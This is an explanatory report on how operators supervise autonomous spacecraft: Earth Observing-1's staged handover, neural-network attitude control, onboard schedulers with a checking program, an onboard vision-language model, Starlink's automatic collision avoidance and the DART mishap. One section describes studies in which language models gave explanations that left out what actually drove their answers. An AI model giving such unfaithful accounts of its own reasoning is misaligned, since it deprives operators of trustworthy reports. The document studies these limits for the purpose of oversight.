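### Earth Observing-1 gained authority in steps

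The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment put a planner on Earth Observing-1, a NASA imaging satellite launched into Earth orbit in 2000, and kept it there. JPL's software let the satellite analyse its own pictures for signs of volcanic activity, floods, ice and cloud, and then change its schedule. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) describes how the satellite's operations team let the software take over.

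| Date | New step |
|---|---|
| March 2003 | The cloud detector runs on board |
| May 2003 | The team tests the route by which the new software sends commands |
| July 2003 | The satellite executes commands that the planner has produced on the ground |
| August 2003 | The team tests loading the full software and switching to it |
| October 2003 | The software takes a dark calibration image and sends it down |
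| January 2004 | The software takes scientific images and sends them down |
| April 2004 | The software analyses images and orders follow-up observations |

In July 2003, the planner still ran on the ground. It produced an ordinary command list, and people could read the whole list before the satellite executed any of it. In October, the software took its first image by itself. The instrument keeps its cover closed for that type of image, so a pointing mistake would have wasted the image but could not have let sunlight into the instrument.

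The staff looked for specific dangers and did not try to judge whether the planner had chosen the best targets. Chien and colleagues give two examples. An instrument could overheat if it stayed on too long, so the staff looked for the "off" command matching each "on" command and checked the time between them. Sunlight could damage an instrument with open covers, so they checked where the satellite would be pointing whenever the covers were open.

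The satellite also had onboard protection against the same two dangers. The planner always scheduled "on" and "off" as a pair. The executive switched the instrument off if it ran too long and would not start a turn while the covers were open. Below both was the satellite's original fault protection, which would shut down the instrument or put the satellite into safe mode. Its fixed rules predated the new software, so a mistake in the planner's model of the satellite could not spread to them. The new software also ran on the data recorder's processor, separate from the main computer's.

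In the last step, the satellite could react to its own pictures, so nobody on the ground could review the resulting commands beforehand. In May 2004 it found volcanic activity at Mount Erebus in Antarctica and scheduled another observation a few hours later. By then, however, the staff had seen many of the planner's lists, and the satellite could choose only among types of observation that scientists had prepared. The layers on board handled the remaining checks.

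The experiment became the normal way of running the satellite and continued until NASA retired it in 2017, so it is much stronger evidence than a test lasting a few days. But it supports only one arrangement, in which the planner outputs a readable list, engineers can write down the dangers as rules, and mistakes mostly result in lost pictures. It is weak evidence about neural controllers, which produce no such list.

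### Neural networks take over the pointing

The University of Würzburg in Germany reported the first use of a neural network to turn a satellite in orbit. On 30 October 2025, during a pass, the network controlled the reaction wheels of InnoCube, a satellite about the size of a shoebox, to turn it from one attitude to another within nine minutes. In *LeLaR* (2025), Djebko, Baumann and colleagues describe how they trained the network entirely in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a score. They then repeated the manoeuvre in orbit and compared the network with the satellite's conventional controller.

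A turn to a given attitude is relatively easy to supervise because the pointing error shows whether it succeeded. The team found that the real satellite behaved differently from the simulated one, but the network coped with those differences in the manoeuvres they flew. Those manoeuvres don't establish whether it would cope with a worn wheel or a faulty sensor.

*AFRL demonstrates neural network control of satellite bus in orbit*, a July 2026 announcement from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), describes a test that went a little further. The laboratory sent a neural network to a small satellite by radio, and within one orbit the network steered the satellite to its objective while "avoiding hazardous conditions" (AFRL, 2026). The network apparently had to balance reaching its objective against avoiding hazards, so a small pointing error at the end would not be enough to show that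 it had controlled the satellite safely on the way.

AFRL stresses that this happened without human intervention, but its announcement leaves unclear whether operators were watching and had no reason to step in, or had no link through which to do so. The satellite was under human supervision only in the first case. It also carried a run-time assurance system, but this ran in shadow mode, recording what it would have done without being able to act. The announcement does not include pointing-error figures or a count of how often this system would have overruled the network. Without that count, outsiders cannot tell how close the network came to a limit.

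Another test of reinforcement learning used Astrobee, a free-flying robot aboard the International Space Station. Winget (2025), in *U.S. Naval Research Laboratory Wins Best Paper Award*, calls it the first successful demonstration of reinforcement learning control on a free-flying robot in space. The test provides little evidence about supervising satellites, because Astrobee works inside the station, where an astronaut can take hold of it.

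### Schedulers that choose what to do next

An onboard scheduler's decisions are harder to score than a turn, because there is no single target to compare them with. In August 2026, the American defence company Shield AI and the simulation company Sedaro announced a test on a NOVI Space satellite. Shield AI's program Hivemind, which had previously flown aircraft, balanced picture requests against the satellite's battery charge, health and pointing. Shield AI (2026) reports in *Shield AI and Sedaro demonstrate trusted autonomy capabilities on NOVI satellite* that the satellite executed 189 of Hivemind's commands in 24 hours, or about one every seven and a half minutes. The satellite led a group of six, but the other five were simulated.

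A second program, Sedaro's SAFE, approved each command before the satellite executed it. Sedaro's chief executive said that this lets operators validate decisions beforehand. But donmcgee (2026) adds, in the trade site SmallSat News article *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy*, that the test needed no real-time intervention by operators. If both accounts are right, people approved the method but the software approved the individual commands, so this was not human-in-the-loop control.

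The companies reported that SAFE approved 189 commands but not how many it rejected, so operators can't tell how much protection it gave. If Hivemind proposed only those 189, nobody has seen SAFE stop a bad command in flight. If Hivemind proposed 400, SAFE rejected more than half, and an operator would want to know whether Hivemind proposed many dangerous commands or SAFE blocked many harmless ones.

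SAFE works by simulating the satellite ahead of time. In an earlier test, Sedaro ran 150 simulations of a satellite's motion, control system, flight software and power supply on a NOVI processor. They ran at more than 200 times real time, so simulating a full 95-minute orbit takes less than half a minute. This is fast enough to check most scheduling decisions, but the check's reliability depends on how closely the simulation matches the real satellite. If the simulation models a healthy battery and the real one has aged as badly as NEOSSat's, SAFE will approve plans that drain it.

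SAFE's check may also not be fully independent of Hivemind. Shield AI uses Sedaro's platform as its main environment for developing and testing Hivemind in space scenarios, and Sedaro describes its onboard simulator as a translation of its existing simulation software. A wrong assumption about the battery could therefore cause errors in Hivemind during development that SAFE would then miss. On Earth Observing-1, different engineers had built the last layer of protection at an earlier time.

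The companies also let SAFE and Sedaro's simulators run the satellite in a second experiment, without Hivemind. The satellite's success rate in opening contact through Iridium, a network of communication satellites, rose by 8 percentage points. Onboard autonomy in this experiment therefore gave operators more opportunities to monitor and command the satellite. The size of the improvement is hard to judge without the starting rate, because a rise from 50 to 58 per cent would remove about a sixth of the failed attempts, while a rise from 90 to 98 per cent would remove four fifths.

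Some scheduling decisions leave no time for human approval. In 2025, JPL tested a method called dynamic targeting on CogniSAT-6, a small satellite built and operated by Open Cosmos, with a processor from the Irish company Ubotica. As NASA explained in *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025), the satellite tilts forward, photographs the area about 500 kilometres ahead, checks the image for cloud and decides where to point its camera. It has 60 to 90 seconds to do this before it passes over that area. Even with a permanent link, a person could perhaps cancel the decision but would hardly have time to review it.

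Ubotica then announced a similar demonstration with a ship on 4 November 2026. According to NewsBreak's *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance* (2026), the satellite detected a vessel in the Pacific and scheduled and carried out its response independently. A mistake does little harm as long as the satellite only takes pictures. It might photograph a wave instead of a ship and miss whatever was scheduled for those minutes. Operators can identify false alarms from the follow-up pictures. Ships that the detector missed produce no follow-up, so operators can count them only if the satellite also sends down a random sample of the scenes it ignored, or if they have the ships' positions from another source.

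### A satellite that answers questions

Operators can ask NAVI-Orbital about its results, which the other systems don't seem to allow. JPL and the company Loft Orbital ran it on the satellite YAM-9, which reached orbit in November 2025, according to Loft Orbital's *YAM-9* (2025). The software uses Gemma 3, a small vision-language model from Google, which takes an image and text as input and produces text. On 16 April 2026, the software classified scenes and described them in words on board. *NAVI-Orbital*, by Delfa Victoria and colleagues (2026), calls this the first demonstration of its kind to their knowledge.

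The satellite made its own decisions about what its images showed, but it did not steer itself or plan its own manoeuvres. One part of the software coordinates the work, a detector classifies and summarises the images, and a dialogue program answers questions about the results. Operators change what the detector looks for by editing a prompt in plain English. According to researchers quoted by ScienceAlert, this replaces writing command sequences, rechecking the onboard software and uploading new program files. The researchers also expect that people without training in command sequences will be able to set tasks.

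The slow procedure, however, was meant to let reviewers check the command script. They can do this because each command has a defined meaning. A prompt such as "find railway hubs" does not specify whether a tram depot counts, and a small change of wording may change what the model includes. Reviewers can test a prompt on stored images before they send it, which would restore some of the check and take a little more time. The researchers did not examine prompts designed to mislead the model, and they describe their work as a feasibility result.

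On the ground, the model classified 7,960 images with an accuracy of 88.16 per cent, getting about 940 wrong. ScienceAlert counted only two live captures in orbit at the time of its report. Even if the model described both correctly, a system that is right half the time would get both right a quarter of the time. YAM-9's images also differed from those used on the ground because they were uncorrected, and nobody had adapted the model to its camera. A larger model might do better, and satellites are getting the hardware to run one. *Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions* (2026) mentions Starcloud-1, which carries a data-centre processor in orbit.

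Accuracy matters more once the satellite stops sending the pictures. Loft Orbital would like its satellites to watch a coast for oil spills and report only when they find one. As an illustration, suppose such a satellite looks at 1,000 scenes, 10 of which show a spill, and gets 12 per cent of both kinds wrong. The accuracy on the ground refers to sorting images into many categories, so it may not apply here. The satellite reports about 9 real spills and 119 false ones, so only about one alert in 14 is real. It also misses about one spill, which is the worse problem for supervision because operators receive nothing about it and have no reason to query the satellite.

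### Whether an answer in words explains a decision

Suppose the satellite reports a railway hub, an operator asks why, and the reply is "because several tracks converge near a large building". This explanation is plausible, but an operator would have to look at how the model produces it to know whether it is the actual reason for the classification.

*Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions* describes how the model produces a reply. The model divides the image into patches and converts them into tokens, the units it computes with. It processes these together with the prompt's tokens, then generates its reply one token at a time, with each new token depending on the image, the prompt and the reply so far. It answers a follow-up question the same way, generating text that fits the image and the conversation without using any record of what determined the earlier classification.

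So the reply can describe the picture correctly and still be wrong about the cause. The tracks may well converge near a building, even though the model responded to the brown colour of the gravel. The reply still has some value, since it comes from the same image and, if the detector and the dialogue program share one model, from the same network. But its plausibility is no evidence that it names the cause, because the model would produce a plausible reply either way.

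Experiments with language models on the ground show that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Newer models that write out their reasoning do better, but not reliably. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to questions. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about a quarter of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent of the time. Both studies used text questions, so the rates may differ for satellite images, but there is no obvious reason why images would make the explanations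 more faithful.

Operators can test an explanation by altering the image and running the detector again. If they black out the converging tracks and it still detects a railway hub, the tracks were not necessary. If they then change the colour of the gravel and the detection disappears, they have found a factor missing from the explanation. This is the same method as rerunning a planner with a little more energy in the battery, and it needs the same kind of material: the original image, the exact prompt, the settings and an identical copy of the model. If a satellite sends only its description to save bandwidth, operators cannot run the test because they don't have the original image.

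Operators also may not have an identical copy on the ground of the network a satellite is running. *Flight Demonstration of On Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT* (Joukhadar, 2026) describes retraining a cloud detector in orbit on the Australian nanosatellite SpIRIT, using labels sent from the ground and images the satellite had taken. This avoids sending large training images down and new network weights up, but the satellite then runs a network that the ground did not produce. The project therefore ran the detector on the same images before and after the update and compared the outputs. Operators can use this comparison over a slow link to see which images the detector now treats differently, without relying on any explanation generated by the network.

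### How much a short test can prove

The Shield AI test allows a rough calculation. Suppose that none of the 189 commands was harmful. If each command has the same probability *p* of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in *n* commands is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest *p* that the test leaves reasonably possible:

*p* ≈ 3/*n* = 3/189 ≈ 1.6 per cent.

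At 189 commands a day, that would still mean three harmful ones daily. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one a year, the satellite would have to run for three years without a harmful command. No demonstration lasts that long, although Earth Observing-1 operated that long in routine service.

Even the long test run would be convincing only if future conditions resembled those of the test. Remote Agent had passed its critical moment thousands of times on the ground, which by the same formula puts the probability of a deadlock below about one in a thousand each time. It then deadlocked within a day of taking over the probe. The formula cannot show whether this was bad luck or whether the timing on the spacecraft made the order of events that caused the deadlock more likely.

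Remote Agent's developers were watching when the engine failed to stop, and they knew the code well enough to find a missing lock in a day. An operator who looks after dozens of satellites and wrote none of their software would probably take longer to notice and diagnose such a fault. Shield AI says its approach significantly reduces operators' workload, but it doesn't report how many hours they work with and without Hivemind. The workload would also have to include the attention that the three companies' engineers gave to the test.

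Nearly all these accounts come from the organisations that built the systems, and companies seldom publicise failed tests. The Remote Agent team published its failure in enough detail for others to learn from it. For the 2026 flights, the comparable details would be the commands that SAFE rejected, the moments when AFRL's shadow system would have stepped in, and the scenes that YAM-9 described wrongly. The satellites or their operators could record all of these during an ordinary test, and other operators would learn more from them than from another report of success.

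## Automatic collision avoidance and what other operators can see

Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation, is by far the largest fleet of satellites that plan and carry out their own manoeuvres. Its satellites made 207,152 manoeuvres to avoid other objects between December 2025 and May 2026, according to SpaceX's (2026) half-yearly report to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses them. These manoeuvres are part of routine service, unlike the short tests of 2025 and 2026, and they affect operators at other companies and agencies, who cannot inspect Starlink's software or veto a burn. For these operators, transparency mostly means knowing where each Starlink satellite will be over the next day or two.

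### From a warning to a manoeuvre

A conjunction is a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit. To find conjunctions, the US Space Force's 19th Space Defense Squadron compares each satellite's ephemeris, a table of predicted positions that accounts for planned burns, with a catalogue of tracked objects. It then sends the satellite's operator a message with both objects' positions at closest approach and the uncertainty of each position.

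Software uses these numbers to calculate the probability of a collision. If the uncertainty is the same in every direction, a common approximation is

*P* ≈ (*R*² / 2*σ*²) × exp(−*d*² / 2*σ*²)

where *d* is the predicted miss distance, *σ* the uncertainty (one standard deviation) and *R* the distance at which the two objects would touch. Suppose two satellites should miss each other by 500 metres, and *R* is 10 metres.

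| Uncertainty | Probability of collision | Above 1 in 10,000? | Above 3 in 10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 1 in 54 million | No | No |
| 200 m | 1 in 18,000 | No | Yes |
| 350 m | 1 in 6,800 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 km | 1 in 500,000 | No | Yes |
| 40 km | 1 in 32 million | No | No |

SpaceX describes a collision probability of 1 in 10,000 as the industry's standard threshold for a manoeuvre. Starlink satellites manoeuvre at a probability of 3 in 10 million. SpaceX also applies miss-distance criteria that it does not specify in its report.

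In the last two rows, the probability falls because the prediction is too imprecise to locate any danger, although the satellites are no safer. An error of 40 kilometres is possible. *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found errors of up to that size immediately after a manoeuvre. A satellite that moves without notice can therefore disappear from another operator's list of risks while it is still on a collision course.

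### Which steps run on board

SpaceX's report mentions an "onboard collision avoidance system" but does not explain how it works. *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* (Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, 2023) gives a detailed account. Several of its authors work for SpaceX. The timings below are from 2023 and may have changed.

| Step | Where it happens | Timing |
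|---|---|---|
| Set the route to the operating orbit | Ground | Before the climb |
| Predict the satellite's path and plan routine burns | Satellite | About every 10 minutes, looking 48 hours ahead |
| Publish the predicted path | Ground | After the satellite reports its position |
| Compare the path with the catalogue | Space Force | Every 8 hours |
| Calculate collision risks and change the plan | Satellite | Almost continuously |
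| Carry out the burn | Satellite | Typically within about 5 hours of the final plan |

The satellite can evaluate alternative paths by itself because the Space Force searches a very large volume around its predicted path and sends messages that amount to a map of everything nearby. If the current path is too risky, the software checks other burns against this map until it finds one that meets the risk threshold, then sends the new plan to the ground at the next reasonable opportunity. Within 12 hours of a planned burn, only the collision-avoidance software may change the plan.

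No person approves the burn in this sequence. The satellite still depends on the ground for its map, which goes out of date. The software also doesn't check for new dangers more than 12 hours ahead, so a manoeuvre sometimes creates a later conjunction that the satellite must also avoid.

Hejduk and colleagues argue that other operators are affected mainly by how fast a computer shares the results of its collision-avoidance calculations, and little by whether that computer is in orbit or on the ground. Based on the 2023 timings, a Starlink satellite could finish planning a maneuver and carry it out between two of the Space Force's screenings.

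### What the manoeuvre counts measure

Starlink's reported manoeuvres have quadrupled in a year and a half. The first two totals below come from Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025), and the third comes from SpaceX, as quoted by Thiele and colleagues.

| Half-year ending | Avoidance manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
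| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

SpaceX lowered its threshold around the time of the largest jump, according to de Selding's *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, so the increase is not a reliable measure of how crowded space has become. The last two rows are easier to compare because SpaceX reported the same threshold for both. The total rose by 39 per cent between them, while the rate per satellite rose from about 36 manoeuvres a year to about 42, so much of the increase came from having more satellites.

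The totals also reveal little about how much danger the satellites avoided. If every conjunction had only just crossed the threshold, the expected number of collisions without any manoeuvres would have been

207,152 × 3 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 0.06,

or about a 6 per cent chance of one collision in six months. If every conjunction had carried a risk of 1 in 10,000, the same sum would give about 21 collisions. To narrow this range, outsiders would need to know how many conjunctions fell into each band of probability. SpaceX does not publish that, nor does it give the number of conjunctions it identified, although the FCC's first question asks for it.

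SpaceX lists 22 cases in which a satellite failed to reduce the collision risk as far as intended. Twelve involved unreliable radar predictions, mostly for objects that cannot steer. Five involved newly launched spacecraft, which can go unscreened for a day to several weeks until the Space Force has catalogued them. In three cases, an outage of Space-Track, the website the Space Force uses to exchange this data, delayed the warning. Only two involved manoeuvring satellites whose operators had supplied poor predictions or none.

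This list is more useful to a supervisor than the total because it shows what the onboard software depends on. By SpaceX's account, the software itself caused none of the failures. Outsiders can't check that from the report, because it gives neither the miss distance nor the collision probability for any of the 22.

Operators may also disagree about whether a manoeuvre was announced. SpaceX complained in an earlier report that the Japanese company Astroscale had manoeuvred a spacecraft without notice. Astroscale replied that it had announced the manoeuvre beforehand and followed Japanese guidelines, according to TechRider's *Starlink a evitat peste 300.000 de coliziuni ale sateliților în 2025*.

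### When two satellites move at once

A small burn soon makes a prediction wrong. Speeding up a satellite along its path by Δ*v* changes how long it takes to go round the Earth, and after a time *t* it is about 3 × Δ*v* × *t* away from where it would have been. For a change of one centimetre per second, the shift after 12 hours is

3 × 0.01 × 43,200 ≈ 1,300 metres.

Another operator who does not know about the burn will look for the satellite more than a kilometre from its true position. If that operator's satellite also manoeuvres by itself, the predicted positions of both satellites can be wrong at once.

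Suppose satellites A and B, which belong to different companies, are due to cross at exactly the same height. Each can climb 400 metres, descend 400 metres or stay at its current height. The table gives their separation at the crossing.

| | B climbs | B stays | B descends |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A climbs** | 0 m | 400 m | 800 m |
| **A stays** | 400 m | 0 m | 400 m |
| **A descends** | 800 m | 400 m | 0 m |

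Satellite A's software assumes that satellite B will stay on its current path, so it calculates that either climbing or descending would leave a safe separation of 400 metres. B's software makes the same assumption about A. If each picks a direction at random, they pick the same one half the time and remain on a collision course, although both have calculated that they are safe. If they run the same software with a rule such as "always climb", they collide every time.

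Two satellites can manoeuvre into each other even when only one is trying to avoid the other. B might descend for a routine orbit correction while A descends to avoid it. Hejduk and colleagues consider the problem unsolvable for two such constellations unless they can exchange plans quickly. They also say that something very similar led to the 2009 collision of the satellites Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251, and Thiele and colleagues blame that collision mainly on operators' insufficient information about manoeuvres. However, Cosmos 2251 had stopped working long before, so the two did not steer into each other.

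The safe outcomes in the table are easy to reach if one satellite moves and the other keeps to its published path. Operators therefore need to agree on which satellite will move, and each must be able to trust the other to keep to the agreement.

### Aeolus and the Chinese space station

In 2019, the two parties had no such agreement when ESA's wind-measuring satellite Aeolus was approaching a Starlink satellite and the probability of a collision kept rising. The European External Action Service's *SOS SOS SOS* gives the sequence of events. ESA contacted SpaceX on Wednesday, 28 August, and SpaceX did not plan to act. The risk passed ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000 on Thursday evening. On Sunday, ESA decided to move Aeolus, which fired its thrusters three times on Monday morning, half an orbit before the closest approach. SpaceNews reported that ESA chose to raise Aeolus's orbit so that it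 would pass over the Starlink satellite.

Early coverage made SpaceX's inaction look like a refusal. Associated Press' *European Space Agency blinks in game of cosmic chicken* (2019) reported that SpaceX had said it would not move its satellite. SpaceX said in a statement, quoted in SpacePolicyOnline's *ESA Urges Automated Satellite Collision Avoidance Systems After Aeolus/Starlink Maneuver*, that the risk was about 1 in 50,000 when the two teams last exchanged e-mails, and that both had agreed no manoeuvre was necessary. The estimate later rose to 1.69 × 10⁻³ (about 1 in 590), but a fault in SpaceX's on-call paging system kept its operator from seeing the further messages.

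The two accounts are compatible, because SpaceX declined to move when the risk was low and never replied when it was high. Its silence at least let ESA plan as if the Starlink satellite would hold its course, and ESA's Holger Krag said afterwards that it was clear who had to react. A late reply followed by a late burn could have produced one of the zeros in the table. Krag still called negotiation by e-mail "an archaic process", according to Business Insider.

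China and the United States disagreed more sharply in 2021. In a note to the UN Secretary-General that December, China reported that its space station, with astronauts on board, had moved to avoid Starlink satellites on 1 July and 21 October. In the second case, the satellite had been manoeuvring continuously, and China did not know its manoeuvring strategy and could not judge the error in its predicted orbit.

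The United States replied in January 2022 that it had found no significant probability of collision and so had sent no emergency warning. It also said it knew of no attempt by China to contact SpaceX or the US military. China's foreign ministry answered that Chinese officials had sent several e-mails and received no reply.

Both sides may have calculated correctly. If American analysts had SpaceX's planned path and the Chinese relied on their own tracking, the two calculations would have had very different uncertainties. The Chinese team could reasonably move a crewed station when it could not rule out a collision, even if someone with better data could. The public statements do not settle the separate dispute over whether anyone sent or received those e-mails.

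### Agreeing on who moves

Under a contract with NASA, SpaceX takes responsibility for every avoidance manoeuvre between their satellites. NASA publishes its satellites' planned burns at least 24 hours ahead and does not change them afterwards. This leaves time for about three rounds of screening before the burn and gives the Starlink satellite a fixed path to avoid. Hejduk and colleagues judge the arrangement effective, but it relies on SpaceX doing all the moving and NASA keeping to its published plans, so it would not work between two constellations that both need to replan within hours.

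SpaceX usually agrees to divide responsibility by time with operators whose satellites climb or descend through Starlink's orbits. The other operator is responsible for manoeuvring well before the conjunction, and Starlink takes over shortly before it, in case the first manoeuvre fails or falls short. The teams then don't have to contact each other about each event. Outside such agreements, other satellites moved to avoid Starlink satellites fewer than 20 times in the latest half-year.

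NASA had an unplanned chance to try a faster system. Its four small Starling satellites, which also plan their own manoeuvres, were due to share a rocket to 550 kilometres, among the Starlink satellites. NASA negotiated a somewhat higher orbit, but the two groups still came near each other. NASA and SpaceX therefore designed a shared ground computer to compare a new path with all the others in less than a minute, compared with eight hours for the Space Force's cycle.

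The designers first wanted this computer to reject any path that created a dangerous conjunction. The last operator to submit a path would then have had to move its satellite, so operators could have avoided this work by updating their predictions less often. The designers also considered having the computer assign each manoeuvre, but companies would have had to disclose private details of their satellites, and foreign operators would probably not have accepted its orders.

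The chosen system works like a noticeboard. Each operator can claim responsibility for a conjunction or refuse it, for instance because its satellite cannot steer. If one operator claims it, the other should hold its course. If one refuses, the other knows at once that it has to move. Licensing agencies can examine the record later. The system still has a loophole, because if operator A must commit 24 hours before closest approach and operator B only 12 hours before, B can wait until A has moved.

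During the test, people would monitor the exchange and could switch it off. The plan was to practise on harmless encounters by lowering the threshold for action, while staff handled any serious conjunction by hand. According to ISS Tracker's *Making multiple breakthroughs in spacecraft swarms*, Starling went on to plan and execute manoeuvres around Starlink satellites by itself. NASA calls the result a potential solution for coordinating traffic in space. The test is good evidence that two autonomous fleets can exchange plans in time, but the two parties had designed the system together and wanted it to work. Sharing plans this way does not help with an operator who never checks them.

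### What operators disclose and what the law requires

Many operators still don't publish enough for others to avoid their satellites. WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026) reported SpaceX's statement in October 2026 that Starlink had met about 650 other manoeuvring satellites that year and that only about half of their operators shared flight paths. Over six months, SpaceX counted about 164,000 close approaches within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre. The number depends on what SpaceX counts as close, but it shows that unannounced manoeuvres by others cause SpaceX the same problem that its own can cause them. SpaceX now publishes updated flight paths every hour.

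Even when operators publish a satellite's path, it can be wrong. SpaceX has received ephemerides that would take a satellite in a stable circular orbit below the Earth's surface or far off course. Other operators understate their uncertainties, which is a less obvious danger. In the earlier table, a stated uncertainty of 100 metres gives a collision probability of 1 in 54 million, so no operator would move a satellite. If the true uncertainty is 350 metres, the probability is 1 in 6,800. Operators would find such errors if they compared old predictions with where the satellite actually went, and SpaceX wants the FCC or another regulator to evaluate the quality of these predictions.

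The Aeolus case shows that operators also need a contact at the other operator who will answer. Some operators list no contact details on Space-Track. SpaceX tries to reach them in other ways, and moves its own satellites if it can't.

US law leaves much of this to the operators. Debris rules that the FCC adopted in 2020 require licence applicants to certify that they will assess every conjunction warning and reduce the risk if necessary. Suitable steps include contacting the other operator and sharing orbit data, but the rules do not settle which satellite has right of way. The FCC proposed a general rewrite of its satellite licensing rules in October 2025, so the wording may change.

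SpaceX volunteered to report on Starlink every six months, and the FCC made this a condition of its licences in 2021 and 2022. The licences also require SpaceX to work with NASA on safety and to send an extra report if three first-generation satellites fail to leave orbit properly within a year. Few other companies have to publish comparable figures. SpaceX has asked the FCC to require them from all operators, including foreign companies that serve American customers. This would benefit SpaceX commercially, but outsiders need such figures to judge whether 22 failures in six months is a good record.

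The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025. It would require operators to subscribe to a collision-avoidance service, and it would also cover foreign companies that sell space services in the EU. As drafted, its rules would apply from 2030.

The US government's Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS) could make sharing easier before then. In August 2026 it had 70 major users and covered more than 11,345 satellites, according to Mediasat's *Starlink satellites dodged collisions over 207,000 times in six months* (2026).

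### How far people could review or stop the manoeuvres

Stopping an automatic system is usually the supervisor's last resort, but a fleet that stopped avoiding collisions would become dangerous within days. Thiele and colleagues' CRASH Clock (Collision Realization And Significant Harm) gives the expected time to a possible collision in low orbit if all satellites stopped manoeuvring and lost control of their orientation.

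They treat satellites like molecules in a gas. For satellites in one layer of space, the rate of collisions is

Γ = ½ × *n*² × *A* × *v* × *V*

where *n* is the number of satellites per cubic kilometre, *A* the area within which two would collide, *v* their relative speed and *V* the volume of the layer. The half prevents the formula from counting each pair twice. For Starlink's main layer at about 550 kilometres in June 2025, they use *n* = 2 × 10⁻⁷, *A* = 300 square metres and *v* = 10 kilometres per second. In a layer 30 kilometres thick, this gives one possible collision about every 11 days.

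For all tracked objects in low orbit, the expected time was 164 days in January 2018, 5.5 days in June 2025 and 2.5 days on 4 May 2026. The chance of at least one possible collision within a time *t* is 1 − exp(−*t*/*τ*), where *τ* is the value of the clock. With *τ* at 2.5 days, a complete halt of one day carries a risk of

1 − exp(−1/2.5) ≈ 33 per cent.

The choice of *A* strongly affects the result. With an area of 300 square metres, every pass within about 10 metres counts as a possible collision, because a tumbling satellite with long solar panels could hit another at that distance. If only passes within 4.8 metres count, the value for June 2025 rises from 5.5 to 23 days. The first version of the paper put the June 2025 value at 2.8 days, as Gizmodo's *New ‘CRASH Clock’ Warns of 2.8-Day Window Before Likely Orbital Collision* reported. The decline is more reliable than any single value,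 because the clock fell by a factor of about 30 between 2018 and 2025 with either distance.

Manoeuvre counts are a better guide than the clock to how many conjunctions people could review, because the clock describes a total loss of control, which no operator would order. Starlink's 207,152 manoeuvres in 182 days come to about 1,140 a day, or one every 76 seconds. If one person spent half an hour on each, SpaceX would need about 70 people working eight-hour shifts every day.

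SpaceX is large enough to hire 70 reviewers, so review is possible in principle. But according to Mediasat, a single conjunction with a collision risk above 1 in 10,000 typically occupies several teams at ESA, and at that level of effort SpaceX would need hundreds or thousands of people. Reviewers would also have little to add in most cases. They would see the same predictions as the software and a risk of perhaps one in a million, and to meet the condition for timely intervention, they would have to act in the few hours between the final plan and the burn.

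Oktenli (2026) argues in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* that crossing a probability threshold should not be enough to authorise a burn. A manoeuvre uses propellant, may interrupt service and changes the predictions for other satellites. The right response to the same probability can therefore depend on how old the data is, whether the other satellite can move and whether a crewed spacecraft is nearby. Mediasat describes a proposal to approve small, reversible corrections in advance, within set limits, and to impose stricter conditions on large orbit changes or burns near protected zones.

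Such a division would keep people involved where their judgment matters most, much as the Starling team planned to handle serious conjunctions by hand. The number of staff needed depends on what share of Starlink's 1,140 daily manoeuvres respond to a collision risk above 1 in 10,000. A single operator could review them all if the share is one in a thousand, but SpaceX would need a team around the clock if it is one in ten. SpaceX's published totals are consistent with either share.

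## What accident investigations show about spacecraft that acted alone

In 2005, NASA's DART spacecraft miscalculated its position in Earth orbit and steered into an object it should have avoided. In 2016, the Japanese observatory Hitomi, also in Earth orbit, broke apart after it tried to stop a rotation that did not exist. NASA and the Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) published enough detail about the accidents to compare what the software calculated with what was happening, and to work out when people on the ground could still have intervened.

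### DART hit its target while calculating that it was backing away

DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) had to find an older communications satellite, MUBLCOM, fly up to it and manoeuvre around it without help from the ground. The mission should have taken 24 hours. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* describes what happened after the launch on 15 April 2005.

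| Time | What the software calculated | What DART did | What the ground could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 8 hours | Position and speed estimates that kept drifting and restarting | Reached an orbit 40 km behind MUBLCOM and 7.5 km below it | Irregularities in the navigation |
| After about 8 hours | Estimates still wrong | Began its approach and fired its thrusters too often | Fuel use well above the plan |
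| 200 m behind the target | Waypoint not reached | Flew on without switching on its distance measurement | Telemetry of the miss, which investigators analysed later |
| 1 min 23 s before impact | A risk of collision, but at the wrong distance and speed | Started its collision avoidance, without effect | Too late for people to react |
| Impact, just under 11 hours | 130 m from the target and retreating at 0.3 m/s | Hit the target while closing at 1.5 m/s | Nobody knew of the collision |
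| 3 min 49 s later | Fuel at its lower limit, although about 30 per cent was left | Left for its disposal orbit | A departure that went to plan |

The trouble began with the way DART corrected its estimates. Its software continuously estimated position and speed and compared them with measurements. When the two differed too much, it discarded the estimates and started again from its main GPS receiver. That receiver's speed reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, so every restart introduced a new error. If nothing corrects it, such an error shifts the estimated position by

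0.6 × 180 ≈ 108 metres

in three minutes, which is about how often DART restarted its estimates.

Navigation software normally removes an error like this by adjusting its prediction towards each new measurement:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

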